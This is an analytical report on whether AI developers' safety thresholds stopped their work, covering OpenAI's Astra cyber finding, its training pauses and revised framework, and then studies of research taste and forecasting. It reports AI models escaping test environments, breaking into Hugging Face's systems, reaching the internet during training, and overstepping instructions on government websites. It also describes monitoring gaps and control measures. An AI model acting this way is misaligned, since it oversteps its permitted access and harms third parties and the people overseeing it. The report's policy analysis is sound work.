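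Later entries are more mixed. In July, Anthropic counted a published policy framework as meeting its goal of producing a roadmap for policymakers, and said it would set a new policy goal. Two days later it changed its rule for updating Claude's constitution, the public document describing how the model should behave. It had planned to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The new rule ties the update to the version most recently used in training. Anthropic called this a clarification, although it also removed a fixed deadline.

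The most revealing entry concerns isolated networks, which would cut the company's most sensitive work off from outside connections. After early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that this was feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It kept the first phase of the work to reach a better-informed view. If it then drops the goal, readers will know the original target, when the doubts began and the company's reasons, but Anthropic will still decide whether "not feasible" means more than that it was unable to achieve the goal.

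## Have other developers' thresholds stopped or changed their work?

In February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its general promise to hold models back, OpenAI still had a written instruction to halt development at its highest threshold. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached that threshold. OpenAI did stop some training that summer, but judging by the dates, its best-known pause was probably due mainly to a security incident in July.

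### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI first published its frontier safety policy in December 2023. The version in force when OpenAI tested Astra, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm from inside the company.

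In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The instruction is strict about when work must stop but lenient about when it can resume, because OpenAI writes the standard for resuming. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no figure. Company leaders decide on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee, and don't need agreement from anyone outside OpenAI.

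The 2025 version also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a kind of ability if a rival releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are easiest to meet when the rival is most reckless, because another poorly protected model then adds less risk. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its posts about Astra. But the advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, so a rival's conduct can influence a decision without any formal adjustment.

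### Had Astra reached the threshold?

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company could not rule this out. OpenAI's posts show that Axios was right at the time, and that OpenAI's assessment changed two weeks later.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said staff had concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary and said Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met it, the first of its models to do so.

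By then OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the model might have seen some of the answers in training. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. Working with experts, it also found new ways to break into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, but it did not.

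But by 1 September a "yes" had few consequences for OpenAI, because in the same post it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It therefore never announced that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the situation the halt was written for. Anthropic likewise had its safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4. The time needed for expert testing may explain the 25 days between the two announcements, but the gap also fits Karnofsky's argument that severe consequences distort such judgements.

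The evidence for the safeguards also came from OpenAI. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Filters and monitoring are supposed to catch what the model doesn't refuse. In tests that tempted the models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The 2025 framework requires staff to set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, but OpenAI didn't give these thresholds in the post, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning.

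### What stopped

OpenAI's "pause" was several partial stops with different causes. Most of them affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had not caught | New tests, further training and closer monitoring |
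| July | Research jobs in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | The July security incident | A review of each type of job |
| Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Mainly the July incident | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | The Critical threshold | A move to a more secure environment |
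| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Additional barriers |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first stop, which shows that OpenAI was already willing to interrupt its work without a threshold. None of the stops covered the whole company. In August, OpenAI continued its product work, other research, and any Astra training that met the new rules. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

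### Threshold or incident?

In July, OpenAI models, not including Astra, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened within weeks of the Astra finding, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives both as causes of the slowdown.

The written threshold probably did not start the two-week pause. OpenAI did not publish the pause's start date, but on 18 August it described the pause in the past tense, while saying that the largest run "remains on hold". If the two weeks were over by then, the pause had begun by 4 August, before staff reached their conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. OpenAI's September post also said that the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and was meant to strengthen its training systems. Before the formal finding, however,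 staff may already have suspected that Astra was unusually capable.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. That may be true of the whole package, which included changes to how it trains models to behave well, but it is less convincing for the two-week pause, given the company's later description.

The threshold had other effects. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slower development and release as required by the framework. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools. Before that, it had monitored only certain kinds of training and testing. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model, and eleven days later a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting to meet them. Without the threshold, OpenAI would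 probably still have paused for two weeks, but it might have released Astra sooner and with weaker protection.

Staff pressure is harder to assess. Axios lists four recent departures, including the company's head of safety systems and two people who had led safety or alignment work. Andrew Freedman, of the non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company disputes this and says the team remains. If the report was right, the company disbanded the team that tested for such dangers shortly before it needed that testing.

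Anthropic also attracted plenty of public attention but did not pause, so attention cannot be the whole explanation. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though they had received internet access by mistake and had not escaped. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them reasons to look responsible but also reasons not to fall behind. OpenAI had suffered the more serious breach and had lost several safety leaders. Either could help explain why the companies acted differently, but comparing only two companies cannot show how much each mattered.

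### The second pause

An incident during training, not a capability threshold, led to OpenAI's September pause. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an AI agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, investigated, and added barriers in two independent layers.

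Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer. By OpenAI's own dates, the pause had started five days before that disclosure, so the disclosure does not explain why the pause began, though it may explain why the public heard about it when it did.

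The episode also tested a rule from August. If monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work went on for about two and a half hours. Unless the alert fell into a less urgent category, staff took far longer than the rule allowed. A time limit like this doesn't stop work automatically, because it depends on busy people making a decision.

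OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again. That makes stopping the default, but the company itself decides when it is confident enough to resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had defended this kind of flexibility in August, arguing that pacing AI development means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. Freedman replied, in effect, that the time companies allow will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

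OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Jain called the bar "extremely high", but she did not say in her statement where it was, so outsiders could not tell whether a later version met the same bar.

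### Rewriting the policy in the middle of a case

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical. It had sixteen months to do so but did not. On 18 August, eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and it then judged Astra under the old version.

The timing looks bad, but OpenAI's main reason is more convincing. It said the policy needed to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the settings where future models would work. The July incident, which didn't involve Astra, had exposed that gap, so the reason would have been just as good if Astra had tested well below the threshold. A second reason, that the document was out of date, is weaker. Axios reports that most of it dates from 2023, but OpenAI had reissued it in April 2025 and could have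 fixed the problem then.

With the rewrite, OpenAI announced changes that were stricter than its old practice. It required stronger isolation and continuous security testing. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that used tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated only High. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. These changes make it unlikely that OpenAI only wanted to escape its own threshold.

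The weak point is outside approval of the rule for when to halt. OpenAI said it "intended" to involve outside organisations in developing its approach, but named none. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research independently investigated the July incident, and OpenAI planned to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay. But testing a model or investigating an accident doesn't give outsiders a say over the rule.

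By late September the new framework was still unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI said it aspired to make these full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe. It also said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

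OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organises safeguards by the stage a model has reached. In the research stage, staff train the most advanced models without an internet connection. Employees then use a model in their ordinary work, and finally the public gets access. Before a model moves to a new stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞.

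OpenAI's most concrete changes concern how work stops. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically. A central system called Control Room can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and if Control Room fails, output from the most advanced models stops. This is a real improvement after the delay on 20 September. The internet rule is also close to a complete criterion, since it has an observable event, a threshold of any contact at all, an automated check and an immediate consequence. But it applies only to a single job, and OpenAI's leaders still decide whether a whole line of models has become too dangerous to develop.

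OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 thresholds by early December. It published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which it said included practices that go beyond the law. If the instruction to halt is one of those practices, it is unclear whether California's duty to publish and explain changes to a safety framework would cover removing it.

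### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other leading developers have also written down conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, as well as plans for updating the policies. Both are common, so a company close to a halt can try to avoid it by revising its policy.

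In their early frameworks, developers differed in how firmly they promised to stop. Google DeepMind said in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, that it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level too soon. Meta made a firmer commitment in its February 2025 framework to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. xAI's 2025 policy allowed for temporarily shutting down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. This was an emergency measure, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's commitments were meant to take effect before an emergency.

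None of the three appears to have announced a halt like OpenAI's. Meta disclosed in 2026 that a model had got into a real organisation's systems during testing, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions. An incident therefore does not reliably lead to a pause either.

### The Seoul commitments

Developers once shared the promise to stop. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies specify risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if safeguards were not in place. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all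 if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

The commitments had a date and a consequence, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. A company could also count an existing policy towards the new commitment. In its progress report for Paris, under the heading of managing frontier risk, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the Preparedness Framework it had published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit.

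Seoul helped make written thresholds normal, and without one OpenAI would have had less reason to restrict work on Astra. But the companies never agreed on a common level at which all of them would stop, so each still has to worry that its rivals will carry on. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a coordinated voluntary pause, though agreement with competitors looked difficult. OpenAI also promised, in a statement of its policy aims, to push for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

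## Do stated criteria improve research taste?

Pre-committed criteria have seldom led researchers to drop an AI safety agenda, but writing them could still be worthwhile if it made researchers better judges of what to work on.

### What researchers mean by taste

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, describes taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he distinguishes taste from technique, such as skill at programming or training models, and says taste is probably harder to develop. Other practitioners use the word for any judgement call with no obvious answer, such as which odd result to investigate or when to give up.

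Olah thinks taste develops slowly because testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year. His exercises provide feedback that takes less work to get but is less reliable. Researchers can ask a mentor to rate their ideas from 1 to 10, or watch what happens when someone else tries an idea they once had.

He also warns that researchers often start on a problem by circumstance and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that every year or two they take a week or two to list the most promising directions and ask which one they would choose if they were starting from scratch. This schedules in advance when to consider revising an agenda, but leaves the decision to the researcher.

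### How a criterion could teach

A dated criterion gives researchers a prediction that can turn out wrong. Suppose the leader of the interpretability group writes down a 70 per cent chance that its tools will win the contest by eight flaws. Forecasters often grade such predictions with a Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The leader would score 0.09 after a win and 0.49 after a loss. Without the written forecast, a leader who lost could easily remember having doubts all along.

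A single result is weak evidence about anyone's judgement. Suppose a researcher gives every project a 70 per cent chance of success, but only half succeed. After four projects, perhaps a year's work, the researcher would typically have two successes. Someone whose 70 per cent forecasts were accurate would have two or fewer about 35 per cent of the time, so this record is very weak evidence of overconfidence. The same person would have 20 or fewer successes in 40 projects less than 1 per cent of the time, but 40 projects would take a decade at that pace. Criteria for whole agendas can be checked even less often, so researchers would have to learn mostly from smaller forecasts along the way, such as what the next experiment will show.

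### When can researchers trust their intuition?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and other experts. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and people need long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders see many fires and soon learn whether a building collapses. Stock traders fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

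Alignment research meets these conditions only in part. An experiment on a small model may give a clear result within hours, but judging whether a project was a good choice takes months. Researchers may not learn whether an agenda reduces the risk from far more capable AI until such AI exists. Even then, the absence of a catastrophe would not show which agenda had prevented it. The cues may also be unreliable, since a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

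Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some parts of their work but not others. They consider it a source of overconfidence, because people cannot easily tell where their skill ends. A researcher who designs excellent experiments could therefore be too sure about which agenda matters.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Stopping rules can mislead in a milder way. A group seldom finds out that it dropped an agenda it should have continued, just as a company seldom finds out that it dropped a good drug early. The group therefore learns mainly from agendas it should have dropped but continued.

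### How well do safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 per cent for judgements reported with strong confidence but 49 per cent overall, so discussion alone did not help.

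If two people each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 53 per cent of the time, each is right about 62 per cent of the time, and if they agree 68 per cent of the time, each is right 80 per cent of the time. The true figures would be lower if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. The comparisons may also have been unusually hard, because the proposals had already survived several rounds of selection. The study could measure only agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better.

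Baig and colleagues traced 23 per cent of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Dated forecasts could settle some of these. Another 21 per cent came from differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, which forecasts cannot resolve.

### What forecasters learn from scores

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to forecast an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The workers received different incentives, such as money or comparisons with their peers, and the academics predicted the effort under 15 of them. The average of their forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts.

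Seniority, citations and experience with the topic did not improve accuracy, although the academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. Past accuracy was more useful. DellaVigna and Pope used it, along with signs of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then outperformed the academics by 15 per cent. A funder choosing judges for an abandonment criterion might therefore do better to rely on candidates' scored forecasts than on their reputations, and to average several opinions. But the participants did not receive scores and try again, so the study does not show whether scoring people makes them better forecasters.

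Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing whether people learn. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a four-year series on world politics, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. Practice also helped, largely independently of training, though people who forecast more may have been more motivated. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, participants received accuracy scores and rankings as each question closed. Because there was no comparison group without scores, the tournaments cannot show how much the scoring contributed.

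The forecasters' confidence also roughly matched their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports overconfidence of 3 per cent, and 1 per cent for people who had training and worked in teams. Kahneman and Klein had considered long-term political forecasting practically impossible, because experts in earlier research did no better than newspaper readers. The tournaments don't contradict this, because their questions closed soon enough for people to learn from the answers. A safety agenda can also provide many questions about next month's experiments, but skill at answering them may not carry over to predicting whether the agenda will reduce risk.

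### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower kind of taste, skill at choosing experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. It gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models tasks such as improving the data used to train a language model. A separate AI agent wrote all the code so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Each participant could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. Measured by computing time, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

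One of the study's side experiments involved something like abandonment criteria. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of waiting for the results. The model commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling an experiment. It cancelled 3.40 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 in the standard version, and was 1.38 times as efficient.

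That result is weak evidence that stated criteria help. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Any gain could also have come from the model's wider literature search or its much longer time to think. The strongest results also don't depend on frequent cancellation. Opus 5.5 cancelled an average of 1.55 experiments per run, compared with 5.38 in the best human attempts.

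The human experts offer a better example of a useful threshold. In the strongest runs Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most efficient models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Clear feedback also seems to matter. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the running scores in four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is what Kahneman and Klein would predict.

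Models do worse at judging untested ideas. Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best human experts at choosing experiments, but close to chance at predicting which safety proposals Baig's researchers would prefer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research that human communities went on to do, and found that the models did much worse, mainly at choosing concrete approaches. The comparison favours people, because an excellent idea that no human pursued would not count as a match. Still, the results suggest that models can get better at choosing experiments without becoming equally good at choosing research directions.

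### Do criteria favour safe bets?

Researchers who have to name a measurable milestone may choose projects that have one, and drop ideas that need years to mature. Scoring their forecasts could make this worse. If a researcher honestly gives a project probability p of success, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. A researcher whose promotion depended on a low score would have a reason to avoid uncertain projects. Forecasting tournaments reduce this problem by comparing people on the same questions.

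Outside judges can also enforce conventional taste. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy, whom Olah quotes, says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by respected mentors, and that everybody initially dismissed most of his best work. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be interviewed.

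*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known test of the worry, compares biologists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets scientists change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance of failure at renewal. According to MIT News, the study tracked work through 2006 by 73 people who won HHMI support between 1993 and 1995, 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects.

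HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group and moved into more novel lines of research. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists and compared changes over time, but HHMI may still have picked people whose promise didn't show in their records. The blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge, "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts the approach would work as well beyond a narrow elite.

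Even if the effect is real, the two systems differ in too many ways for the study to isolate the effect of fixed deliverables. HHMI also judges its scientists, but later and on broader grounds. The result is therefore a reason to avoid early, narrow criteria for exploratory work, but little reason to avoid a demanding review after five or ten years. The study also measured what scientists produced, not whether their judgement improved.

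TasteVal is weak evidence that clear scores and short budgets discourage invention. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality, and none was classified as having a truly new component. The human submissions had none either. Most people combined known methods, and 8 per cent substantially changed one. However, 40 hours of computing may be too little for a new idea to succeed under any scoring system.

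### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether setting abandonment criteria improves research taste. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to three groups. The criteria group would write a complete criterion for each project, estimate the chance of meeting it, and have their estimates scored. The forecasting group would make the same predictions and have them scored, but would not commit to stopping. The planning group would spend the same amount of time on ordinary project plans. If the forecasting group improved more than the planning group, the difference would be due to the scored predictions. Any further gain in the criteria group would be due to the stopping rule.

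After two years, all participants would forecast the results of the same set of experiments that other laboratories were about to run. Judges who didn't know which group each person was in would also track how well that person's next project went. The funder would have to keep funding a random share of the projects that missed their criteria, because otherwise nobody could tell how many projects were stopped wrongly.

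The main obstacle is recruiting enough researchers. Suppose half of the planning group chose a next project that succeeded, and stated criteria raised this to 60 per cent. The study would need about 385 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring forecasts instead would require fewer people, since each person could make dozens, but forecasts reflect only part of research taste.

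A version with AI agents would be easier. Researchers could run two copies of the same model on tasks like TasteVal's, give both the same amount of thinking, and tell only one to set kill criteria. Judging by the spread in Jaffe and Sherburn's results, detecting a 1.38-fold gain would take about 25 tasks instead of the six they used for that comparison. With six runs per task for each copy, at roughly $400 a run, the experiment would cost about $120,000, not counting the work of designing the tasks. It would show whether kill criteria help a model choose experiments, but not whether they help people choose agendas.
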